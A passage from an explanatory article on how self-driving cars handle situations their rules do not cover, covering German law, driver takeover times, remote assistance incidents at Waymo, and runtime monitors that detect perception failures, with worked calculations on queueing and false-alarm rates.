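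The duty to stop rather than break the law works well for the fallen tree, provided the car has time to brake. It also works when every way forward breaks some rule. It doesn't apply when the rules leave the choice open, as at the spilled load, where the car may lawfully go first or wait and so can continue without a breach. Another provision of section 1e may help there, because it requires a minimal risk state whenever the system reaches its limits, but the car has to detect that it has reached them. The duty to stop also doesn't apply when an officer waves the car through a red light, since obeying a lawful order is not a breach.

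If the car is too close to the tree to stop, section 1e's requirements for accident avoidance apply instead. The system must aim to avoid and reduce harm. If it cannot avoid harming one thing or another, it must give human life the highest priority, and it may not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The statute therefore sets a partial ranking. The fault-based ranking from Censi and colleagues would be hard to reconcile with it wherever the collision ranked as preferable might kill a person.

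A driverless car that must stop and wait for approval before every small infraction may hold up everyone behind it, whereas a human driver crosses the line and passes the tree in seconds. The bill does allow the car to request help early in some situations it cannot manage alone, and the supervisor can then prescribe a manoeuvre. German rules also require someone to remove a car in a minimal risk state from the road without delay. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association, calls for a workable reading of that requirement, in line with the rules for conventional vehicles.

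Germany has had little chance to see how well its default works. Neither Level 3 nor Level 4 systems had entered its market on a significant scale by May 2026, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages.

### Does a missing rule call for a safe default?

When no traffic rule applies, a moving self-driving car still has to respond somehow. At 100 km/h, it covers almost 28 metres every second, and even holding its speed and lane is a response. Whatever the software does in these cases is its default, even if nobody designed it. Since there is no driver to correct a bad default, the maker has good reason to choose a safe one in advance.

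Stopping is not always the right choice. A car that stops when an officer waves it on blocks the intersection. According to Police1, driverless vehicles stopped at dead traffic lights and in the middle of intersections during a major power cut in San Francisco in 2025.

A situation can have a right answer even when no rule covers it. When Hogan first encountered a traffic break, both the term and the manoeuvre were unfamiliar. Hogan still slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car, because its flashing lights and swerving made the officer's purpose fairly obvious. A car that could reliably work out such purposes would need its default less often, but it would still need one for when it could not work out what was going on.

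A sceptic might object that a default, such as "if no other rule applies, stop in the safest place you can reach", is itself a rule. Either it covers every scene the other rules miss, in which case the full set of rules is complete, or it leaves some out and is incomplete like the others.

The objection correctly describes a default, which works like the "else" branch in a computer program and runs when none of the earlier conditions holds. Every scene gets an answer without anyone having to list the scenes the default covers, but not every answer will be good. The German version relies on open-ended terms such as "the safest possible place", and any version needs exceptions, for example for a level crossing or a tunnel on fire.

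Still, these gaps are narrower than the ones in the ordinary rules. To stop reasonably well, a car needs to know where free space is, how quickly it can brake and what is behind it. It can stop this way without knowing what a traffic break is, especially if it has kept a safe distance beforehand.

The more serious problem is making the default take effect at the right moment. Suppose designers add a rule that favours lower speed. If they rank it above making progress, the car will never set off, because standing still always scores better. If they rank it below, progress takes priority whenever the two conflict, and the car drives for the gap between the patrol cars. No fixed ranking gives the right result both on an ordinary road and at a traffic break. The cautious rule must move above progress only when the system gets a signal that its rules don't cover the scene.

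The German duty also depends on what the car recognizes. A car that classifies a line of patrol cars as slow traffic will calculate that it can lawfully overtake them, so it will have no reason to stop under section 1e.

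## How far can a human serve as the fallback?

When a car's rules do not cover a situation, the car can pass the problem to a human, either someone in the car who takes the controls or someone elsewhere who sends advice. Either person needs time to respond, while the car is still on the road.

### Taking over from inside the car

A Level 3 system depends on its fallback user to respond to a takeover request. Researchers usually measure takeover time from that request to the driver's first deliberate action, such as braking or turning the wheel. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies, mostly from driving simulators. Average times in the experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

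Drivers responded sooner to a takeover request when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration instead of only a light. They took longer if they were holding a phone or tablet, or looking at something other than the road. Individual times varied more when the average was long, so a system designed around the average driver would give many slower drivers too little time.

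The time drivers need to take over can vary widely when nothing seems urgent. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, found that 26 drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control at 70 mph with no hazard ahead.

A driver can take over quickly and still drive badly. Weaver and DeLucia (2022) pooled 48 articles in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*. Drivers busy with another task took over later and drove worse afterwards, especially if the task made the same demands on them as driving does. Giving drivers extra information during the takeover made no clear difference. Simulator results may be too favourable, because volunteers expect something to happen within the hour, while the owner of a Level 3 car may go for months without a takeover request.

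UN Regulation 157 sets the sequence for handing control back to the driver in Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. At that speed, a car covers 36.1 metres every second.

| Time since the request | What happens | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The system asks the driver to take over and keeps driving | 0 metres |
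| 4 seconds at the latest | The request becomes more insistent and includes a vibration or similar physical warning | 144 metres |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver has not responded, the car switches on its hazard lights and begins an automatic stop | 361 metres |
| About 19 seconds | The car reaches a standstill | 524 metres |

The last row assumes that the car brakes at 4 m/s², normally the maximum the regulation allows for this stop. The braking distance is v²/2a = 36.1²/8 = 163 metres. If the driver doesn't respond, the system therefore controls the car for more than half a kilometre.

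A driver can be a useful fallback when the system sees a problem coming, such as the end of the motorway. Edge cases often give less warning. If the system recognises a strange obstacle 150 metres ahead, the car reaches it in just over four seconds, long before the ten-second wait is over. Regulation 157 therefore requires the system to make an emergency manoeuvre itself when a collision is imminent. After a severe fault, the car may also begin its automatic stop without waiting.

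### Advice from elsewhere

A driverless taxi may have no passenger, or one who cannot drive, so its maker relies on remote assistance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote agents do not watch the cars continuously. The car sends a specific request, an agent responds, and the automated driving system can use or reject the advice.

A request to a remote agent can be a yes-or-no question about something in the camera images. The agent may also approve a manoeuvre the car proposes or suggest a way past an obstacle. Some companies allow remote staff to do more. Tesla's can take control and drive the car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, had put 14 questions to seven American companies.

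In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. They worked from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Only an American team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped car, as The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports.

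None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often their cars need help. Without that figure, outsiders cannot judge whether 70 agents are plenty or barely enough.

Among the companies that gave figures, average one-way latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and agent, ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, while May Mobility reported a worst case of 500. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance.

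A car travelling at 50 km/h moves 7 metres during a signal's 500-millisecond round trip, which matters a great deal if someone is steering it remotely. The signal delay matters much less when a remote agent is answering a question from a stationary car, because it is usually far shorter than the several seconds the agent needs to look at the scene and any wait while the agent helps other cars.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

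On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, came towards a school bus that had stopped to pick up children. The bus was flashing red lights and had extended its two stop arms, and Texas law required traffic in both directions to wait. The Waymo stopped, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

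The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Four human drivers had passed the bus since the Waymo stopped, and a fifth followed the Waymo past it. Nobody was hurt.

A month earlier, Waymo had recalled its software over school buses, and the federal road safety regulator opened a query into that recall in November, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

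Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or saw outdated images. A missing licence seems unlikely, because the staff without American licences worked overseas and this agent was in Michigan. A short delay in the images doesn't convincingly explain the error either, since the stop arms were still out when the car moved off. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent gave the wrong answer.

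The companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. That safeguard works when the advice conflicts with something the car has already established. For example, if an agent suggests a path through a pedestrian, the car can detect the pedestrian and refuse. In Austin, the car had much less to check the answer against, because its question was about the very fact it needed for the check.

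The car could still have weighed the answer against its own evidence. Suppose its cameras make it 90% likely that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is:

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8%

A car that always followed the agent's instructions would pass a loading school bus in about one in twelve such cases, to save a short wait. The real risk could be higher because the agent sees through the same cameras as the software, so glare that makes the software misread the scene may also mislead the agent. For questions like this, the maker could require a second agent to agree before the car moves.

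### The power cut of 20 December 2025

In Austin, one person gave one wrong answer. In San Francisco a few weeks earlier, many cars had waited too long for any answer.

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars followed a rule to treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

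The cars also sometimes sent requests for an agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the requests spiked. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told city supervisors in March that the cars handled the outage early on, but requests increased as it continued into the evening. Agents took longer to answer, and cars waited at junctions for their replies.

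Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that each lasted at least two minutes. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., so each car stopped about twice on average. Some accounts instead describe the stoppages as more than 1,500 stalled cars.

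At least three Waymos obstructed emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Crews had to retrieve more than 60 cars manually. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo had earlier told the state utilities commission that its cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances".

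The city could not get through to the company either. Its emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo suspended service that evening and sent its cars to park or return to their depots. A state law that took full effect in July 2026 requires companies to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

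Accounts differ on whether the mobile network also failed. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that 5G service failed and the cars lost contact with their base. Waymo blames a backlog of requests. Both problems may have occurred, but if Waymo's account is right, lost connections cannot explain everything, because a request has to reach the company before it can join a backlog.

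Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, rejected the idea that the outage was an edge case. "California loses power all the time," she said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). She is right about dark traffic lights, which Waymo had planned for, but the design did not allow for hundreds of cars seeking confirmation at around the same time. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

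### Why the queue grew so quickly

A simple calculation can show how a staff large enough for most days becomes overwhelmed. If all 3,000 Waymo cars are on the road, and we guess that each sends one request for help an hour and that each request takes an agent one minute, then about 50 requests arrive every minute. On average, 50 of the 70 agents are busy.

If the cars ask for help independently of one another, the number of busy agents typically varies by about √50, or 7, either side of the average of 50. The company's 70 agents exceed that average by almost three times this variation, so it rarely runs out. Erlang C, a standard formula for call centres, gives a chance of about 0.5% that a car has to wait.

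Then the lights go out in part of one city, and each of the 800 cars there starts requesting help once every ten minutes. Together these cars send 80 requests a minute, while the other 2,200 cars still send about 37. The agents can answer only 70 of these roughly 117 requests a minute, so the queue initially grows by about 47 cars a minute.

A waiting car does not send another request, so the growth gradually slows. If agents answer in order of arrival, the wait in minutes, W, settles where the cars send exactly as many requests as the agents can answer:

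800 / (11 + W) + 2,200 / (61 + W) = 70

Each denominator is the total time a car spends driving until its next question, waiting for an agent and getting an answer. Solving for the wait gives about 9.6 minutes. At any moment, about 370 of the 800 cars in the dark area are waiting. About 300 cars elsewhere are also waiting, because a car in Phoenix with an ordinary question joins the same queue.

A company that plans for independent requests may become more vulnerable as it grows. With four times as many cars, the average number of busy agents rises from 50 to 200, but the typical variation only doubles, from 7 to 14. To keep the same margin relative to that variation, the company needs about 240 agents, rather than four times its original 70, or 280. But a power cut that affects four times as many cars produces four times as many requests, and the company has fewer agents per car to answer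 them.

The example does not reconstruct the December event. Seven thousand crossings over eleven hours is about 11 a minute, so a one-minute check at every crossing would keep only about 11 agents busy. The real requests may have come in short peaks or taken much longer to answer, or Waymo may have distributed them badly among its agents.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith suggests that poor sorting of requests could have compounded the delays. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have had to free one car before advising the next. If so, hiring more agents would solve only part of the problem.

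Jain told the supervisors that Waymo can add agents as demand rises, but the company would not give numbers. In the example, the queue reaches hundreds of cars within about ten minutes, so any extra agents would have to start almost immediately.

Waymo's other remedy was to reduce the cars' requests for human help by giving them information about regional outages, so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights "more decisively". This addresses the cause of the backlog, but only for power cuts. An earthquake or a flood could make every car request help at once for a different reason. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were also involved in gridlock during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations.

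### Is the advice still worth having?

The makers argue that a second opinion improves decisions. In a letter to Markey, quoted in *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*, Waymo calls remote assistance "a helpful safety redundancy" and says the exchanges usually last only seconds. The newsletter Changing Lanes compares it to a taxi driver radioing a dispatcher when something is unclear, and considers it necessary infrastructure rather than evidence that the technology has failed.

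Even Markey (2026), in a letter asking the federal regulator to investigate, accepts that remote assistants are not inherently unsafe and may provide important redundancy. Without a remote assistant, the car that stopped for an empty bag in SAE's example might have blocked the lane until someone came to collect the car.

But an occasional good answer does not show that the advice improves safety overall. The companies could provide better evidence by publishing how often an agent's answer changed what the car would have done and how often the change was right, but they have not published even how often the cars request advice.

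Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco draws the opposite lesson from the power cut. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection and that less human involvement would make them safer. Removing the confirmation checks would have shortened the queue, but it would also have left the cars' decisions unchecked at junctions where human drivers were also improvising. Nobody outside Waymo knows how many mistakes those checks prevented.

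Cummings wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman also want companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. The queue calculation supports such conditions, because one event can affect more cars in a larger fleet.

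### When the connection fails

A car that loses its link while waiting for advice can stay stopped or use its own software to find a better place to stop. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars go to a minimal risk condition, typically at the roadside, if they cannot reach an agent in time. The office points out that this assumes the car can get there without the agent's help.

Remote driving creates a harder problem. Suppose an ADS is not designed for construction sites, so a remote driver steers the car through one, and the connection drops halfway. The ADS is outside its ODD, so it cannot be relied on to stop safely. The car might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it.

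*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) proposes allowing remote driving only where the car can still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself, using a system built solely for that purpose. At present, companies choose where to allow remote driving mainly by network quality. A second network helps, but the manufacturer does not control the phone masts, so it cannot guarantee a connection. Under the proposal, the car's safety would no longer depend on that guarantee.

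The car needs to perceive what is around it and choose where to stop, because simply braking in a straight line could be unsafe. Several of the same researchers found this in earlier simulations of an urban road with another vehicle behind the car.

A backup system could cope with a construction site that defeats the full ADS because stopping is easier than driving through. The backup would have to find free space and avoid people and vehicles, but it would not have to work out which row of cones marks the lane. Where the backup cannot manage this, the proposal rules out remote driving, so companies would lose remote drivers in some of the places where they most want them. Brettin and colleagues illustrate the idea with a worked example, but tests on real roads would be needed to show how much of the network remains usable.

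In 2017, the German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving set out 20 rules. Rule 19 requires a vehicle in an emergency to enter a "safe condition" without human assistance. The commission did not settle what counts as safe, and called for a common definition.

Section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act is compatible with this rule because the car stops somewhere safe before it asks for approval. In San Francisco, the cars waited for answers at the junctions, which does little harm for a few seconds but blocks the street if the answer takes ten minutes. According to Smith, a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 because it depends on a person to complete its fallback.

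A maker can have people help its cars without depending on them for safety. If a car asks for help at a junction and gets no answer within, say, 20 seconds, it could cross under its four-way-stop rule if its sensors show that this is safe, or otherwise leave the junction and park. A late answer might then delay the passenger, but the car could wait for it somewhere safe.

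## How does a car detect that it does not understand the scene?

The hardest step in a safe fallback is detecting the problem, and a car that requests help at a dark junction has already done that. If the software confidently misreads a scene, the fallback never starts, which may be why some Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes.

A car can misunderstand a scene even when every part works, because the system's specification or performance falls short. Engineers call this shortfall a functional insufficiency. To catch it, a car needs a runtime monitor, a component that checks during driving whether the system's inputs, outputs or plans are still trustworthy.

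*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) divides monitors by what they check: whether conditions are still within the operational design domain (ODD), whether the sensor data resembles the training data, or whether the model itself is behaving abnormally. The test case was software that finds runways for landing aircraft, but the same division works for cars.

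### Checking the conditions

An ODD monitor compares measurements such as position, time, speed and rainfall with fixed limits. These checks need little computation and are fairly dependable, but they miss every strange scene inside the limits, including the trench that stopped the taxi.

Checking some limits also requires the same perception software that needs checking. If an ODD excludes roadworks, the car has to recognise roadworks to detect that it has left the ODD. If the software classifies a row of cones as litter, the car also fails to detect the exit. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), which evaluates a monitor for perception errors, assumes that the car has a working monitor for ODD exits.

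### Looking for disagreement

Most self-driving cars carry several kinds of sensor, so a monitor can compare their results. If the camera software places a lorry 40 metres ahead and the radar places it at 25, at least one of them is wrong. The comparison does not always reveal which, as *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out, so the car cannot simply switch to the better sensor.

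Sensors also disagree for ordinary reasons. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines objects that only the camera or only the lidar detects. Camera-only detections were most common at 10 to 30 metres, where lidar returns were thinning but the image was still sharp. The causes changed with distance and interacted, so no rule based on a single variable could capture them. A monitor with one fixed limit for disagreement would probably raise many alarms in normal traffic.

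Comparing sensors doesn't help when they agree but the software misinterprets what they detect. At the traffic break on Interstate 280, the camera, radar and lidar could all have reported the patrol cars' positions correctly even if the software misinterpreted what the cars were doing.

Developers can also train several networks from different random starting points, give them the same image and measure how much their answers vary. Wide variation suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. But the networks usually learn from the same data, so they may all make the same mistake.

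A monitor can also look for inconsistency over time. Tracking software predicts where each object should be in the next frame, and the monitor measures the gap between that prediction and the new observation. An object whose label changes from pedestrian to signpost and back within a second is suspicious. This check misses consistent errors, such as mistaking a stop sign printed on an advertising board for a real one in every frame.

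### Using the network's own confidence

A network that classifies objects gives each class on its list a probability. Entropy measures how evenly it spreads them:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose the classes are car, lorry and pedestrian. Probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% give an entropy of 0.11, while 40%, 35% and 25% give 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10. The monitor raises an alarm when the entropy is high.

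A classifier's probabilities have to add up to 100% even if the object belongs to none of its classes. A network that was never trained on fallen chimneys may classify one as a lorry with 98% confidence, so a monitor that flags high entropy raises no alarm. Entropy can also be high for a harmless reason, for example when a distant vehicle could be either a car or a small van.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these methods confuse uncertainty with unfamiliarity. They find that larger models and more data do not fix this, because the network learned to tell known classes apart, which is a different task from recognising that an object belongs to none of them.

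### Measuring how unfamiliar an image is

An out-of-distribution input is sensor data unlike the data a learned component was trained on. To detect one, a monitor passes the image through a network that turns it into several hundred numbers, called features. Images with similar content tend to have similar features, so the monitor measures how far the new image's features are from those of the training images, or how densely the training images' features are clustered around them.

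Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) compared many versions of this method in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*. The normal images came from Cityscapes, a collection of urban street scenes, and the odd ones from Lost and Found, which shows real road hazards in similar surroundings. They set each version's alarm threshold to flag 5% of the normal images.

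At that threshold, the best version missed 16% of the odd images, while entropy missed 88%. Energy, a score that combines the network's raw outputs before they become probabilities, missed 97%. Flagging 5% of all images at random would miss 95% of the odd ones, so energy was no better than chance on this test.

The best version took features from a large model already trained on varied images and used a second network to estimate how common each combination of features was. Its performance still depended on the kind of change. It detected every image with artificial raindrops on the lens but missed about a third of real rainy scenes shot through a clear lens.

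Feature distance has a similar problem to entropy. Li and colleagues argue that an image can lie far from the training examples without containing anything new, and that a new object can have features close to those of a familiar one.

### A fast alarm and a slower second opinion

A semantic anomaly is a scene in which familiar objects are combined in an unusual way. For example, a lorry may be carrying traffic lights to a building site, and a car that obeys those lights may brake in the middle of a motorway. Language models may help detect these anomalies because their training text includes a great deal about lorries, cargo and traffic lights.

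Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, proposed using such models at two speeds. Their fast detector runs continuously. Object-recognition software produces a short description of the scene, and a language model turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The detector compares this with stored embeddings from ordinary drives. In the simplest version, the anomaly score is:

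s = −(highest cosine similarity to any stored embedding)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The anomaly score is the negative of this similarity, so a scene that closely matches an earlier one scores near −1 and an unfamiliar scene scores higher. Sinha and colleagues score each stored scene against all the others and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these scores. About 5% of ordinary scenes should then raise an alarm, if future drives resemble the stored ones.

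An alarm starts the slow part, in which a larger language model assesses whether the anomaly is dangerous and which fallback to use. Meanwhile, the vehicle follows a path that keeps its fallbacks available.

Sinha and colleagues tested the fast detector in a driving simulator, on scenes based on documented failures of self-driving perception. The best text-based version detected 95% of the anomalies and falsely flagged 5% of normal scenes. That result is inflated because the researchers gave the detector the simulator's true list of objects instead of the output of real recognition software. A version that worked directly from images detected 86%, with the same false alarm rate.

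The image-based version did much worse when the stored drives came only from routes without the planted anomalies. Its false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 57% because it flagged slight differences in the appearance of new streets. A robotaxi company could face the same problem when it opens in a new city.

Recognising the objects and computing the smallest embedding took about 0.05 seconds on a computer suitable for vehicles. GPT-4, reasoning step by step on a remote server, took about 19 seconds to reply, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel more than 260 metres.

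### What later tests have found

A vehicle can avoid this delay by doing the slow reasoning before anything goes wrong. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) describes a system that periodically identifies possible fallback locations and dangers to avoid, then stores the results so the vehicle can quickly plan a safe path when an alarm comes. The tests used drones that looked for roofs to land on, so they are weak evidence of how well the method would work for a car stopping in traffic.

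Other researchers have made the model faster. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, as a monitor running beside the driving software. The model examined five frames from each five-second stretch of video and answered "Anomaly" or "Normal". The videos were scripted clips like those British learner drivers use to practise for the hazard perception test.

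*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that judges the car's response as well as the scene. From the start of a clip, the model generates the action a driver should take, then compares it with what the car did. For example, a car should drive past a picture of a stop sign on a billboard, so braking for it is abnormal. The clips are artificial, though some scenarios are based on real incidents.

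| Test | Anomalies detected | False alarms | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runwal and colleagues, hazard perception clips | 51 of 66 (77.3%) | 84 of 180 (46.7%) | 0.485 seconds |
| Adejumo and colleagues, generated clips | 85 of 110 (77.3%) | 15 of 125 (12%) | 46.9 seconds (median, from a variant of the method) |

The equal detection rates are a coincidence, because the two tests used different material and defined anomalies differently. Runwal and colleagues describe 224 clips, but their counts add up to 246. Their monitor's true delay is longer than its computing time, because a new stretch of video began only every two seconds and a hazard could appear just after the previous stretch ended.

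Runwal and colleagues also tried compressing the model more heavily to save time. The most compressed version detected only 7 of the 66 anomalies (10.6%) and flagged 10% of the normal cases, so its alarms barely distinguished between the two. Yet its accuracy rose from 59.8% to 68.7%, because most cases were normal and it labeled nearly every case "Normal". A maker choosing a monitor by accuracy would therefore have picked the version that missed most anomalies.

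The slower method of Adejumo and colleagues cannot trigger a fallback, because it can judge the car's response only after the car has responded, and then takes most of a minute on a data-centre chip. It could still help engineers search recorded drives. In the variant with a reported breakdown, it caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a picture, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, such as a fire hose across the lane. Failures to react are generally more dangerous than needless reactions.

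### Why most alarms are false

Dangerous misunderstandings are rare, so even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. An example shows how large the effect can be. Apart from the detector's two rates, which match the best text-based result from Sinha and colleagues, all the numbers are assumptions:

- Each scene lasts ten seconds.
- The car misunderstands one scene in 100,000, or about one in every 278 hours of driving.
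- The detector flags 95% of misunderstood scenes and 5% of the others.
- The car stops at every alarm.
- One misunderstood scene in 20 leads to a crash if the car does not stop, and stopping always prevents it.
- One needless stop in 10,000 causes a crash, for instance when the vehicle behind fails to brake.

The chance that an alarm is genuine is:

(0.95 × 0.00001) / (0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.019%

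Only about one alarm in 5,300 is genuine, and the car stops needlessly every 200 seconds or so.

The maker can raise the threshold so that only stranger scenes set off the alarm, but the detector will then miss more misunderstood scenes. To put numbers on this, suppose that the scores of both kinds of scene follow bell curves of equal width. Over a million scenes, or about 2,800 hours of driving, ten of which the car misunderstands, the results are:

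| False-alarm rate | Misunderstood scenes missed | Needless stops | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 50,000 | 5.03 |
| 1% | 1.7 | 10,000 | 1.08 |
| 0.1% | 4.2 | 1,000 | 0.31 |
| 0.01% | 6.7 | 100 | 0.34 |

At its most sensitive setting, the monitor misses almost none of the scenes the car misunderstands, but the car crashes ten times as often as it would without a monitor. The best setting in the table misses four in ten of these scenes.

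The right threshold depends on what the car does when the alarm goes off. Many false alarms are acceptable if the car's first response is mild. Suppose it slows down briefly instead of stopping, and this prevents the same crashes but causes a new crash only once in a million times. The 5% setting then becomes the best of the four, with about 0.08 expected crashes.

A second check can also filter the alarms. In a separate test on written scenarios for an air taxi, GPT-4 recognised 89% of the dangerous anomalies and wrongly chose a fallback for 10% of the harmless ones. If it did equally well on the alarms in our example, it would cut the needless stops from 50,000 to 5,000. Expected crashes would fall to 0.58, still slightly more than with no monitor. Ordinary street scenes might be easier to dismiss than the test's harmless anomalies, so the filter could prevent more needless stops in practice.

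Runwal and colleagues suggest requiring several alarms in a row before the car acts. If the errors were independent, requiring two alarms would reduce a 5% false-alarm rate to 0.25%. But consecutive video frames are similar, so a misleading shadow may set off both alarms, and waiting for the second one delays the car's response.

Their hazard analysis treats a needless fallback as a hazard and requires at least 80% of alarms to be genuine. They report that the monitor meets this target, with 82.8% of its alarms genuine in a test on still images. However, 79% of those images showed damaged roads. The monitor flagged 47% of the damaged roads and 38% of the undamaged ones. At these rates, if only one image in 1,000 showed damage, about one alarm in 800 would be genuine. Makers therefore can't use a test set full of anomalies to judge whether a monitor meets this kind of target.

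False-alarm rates can also change after testing. In *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, one monitor had a target false-alarm rate of 5% but reached 26.5% in use. Another, which compared several possible actions for the same moment, had a rate of only 2.3%, but acting on its alarms still did more harm than good overall.

A monitor can keep adjusting its threshold as it collects new data, but how well it detects failures depends on which data it uses. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested this on simulated robots. When the threshold changed after every task, false alarms fell to 0.5%, but the monitor flagged only 29% of the failing tasks. When it changed only after successful tasks, the monitor flagged 94% of the failing tasks, with 8.2% false alarms. The false-alarm rate still climbed to between 19% and 37% when several conditions changed at once.

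On the road, a company may not know which alarms were false. If a car stops and nothing happens, the alarm may have been needless, or the stop may have prevented a crash. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns against counting an alarm as false just because the intervention worked.

### Unfamiliar data and actual danger

Even a perfect novelty detector would not reliably detect danger. A carnival float in the opposite lane may look unlike anything in the training data, yet the car can drive past it safely. A child stepping out from behind a parked van is a familiar situation, but an extremely dangerous one.

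Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, want developers to test whether a monitor catches the model's errors. They found that very good results at detecting novel inputs could give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by novelty detection did not identify the one that caught errors best. Models also make mistakes on familiar data. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that they often misclassify even some of their own training examples.

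Keser and colleagues provide some evidence that perception software makes more errors on unfamiliar images. They tested software trained on Cityscapes on images of Indian streets. Keeping only the most familiar quarter of the images raised one model's score, which measures how well its labelled regions overlap the true ones, from 43.6% to 49.4%. That score is still low, even after discarding three-quarters of the images. A car that stopped for every unfamiliar view would stop very often and avoid only a modest share of the errors.

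An alternative is to monitor whether the plan is safe. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor that calculates how much a wrong prediction about another road user would worsen the car's plan. For example, the software might predict that a cyclist will turn left, but the cyclist goes straight on. The monitor raises an alarm if the car is about to cross the cyclist's path, but not if the car is already stopping at a red light, because then the mistake doesn't affect its plan. This should remove many needless stops, because prediction errors are frequent and most are harmless.

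*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) compares several ways to flag unsafe plans from a driving model that writes a short explanation before each planned path. Its monitor uses a second language model and the layout of the lanes to check whether the path carries out the stated manoeuvre. Among 100 plans with sound explanations, nine were unsafe. The best version of the monitor flagged seven of the nine, along with 18 of the 91 safe plans. On the same plans, a detector of unusual camera images flagged three unsafe plans and 16 safe ones, and a check for vehicles within two seconds' reach flagged four unsafe plans and 33 safe ones.

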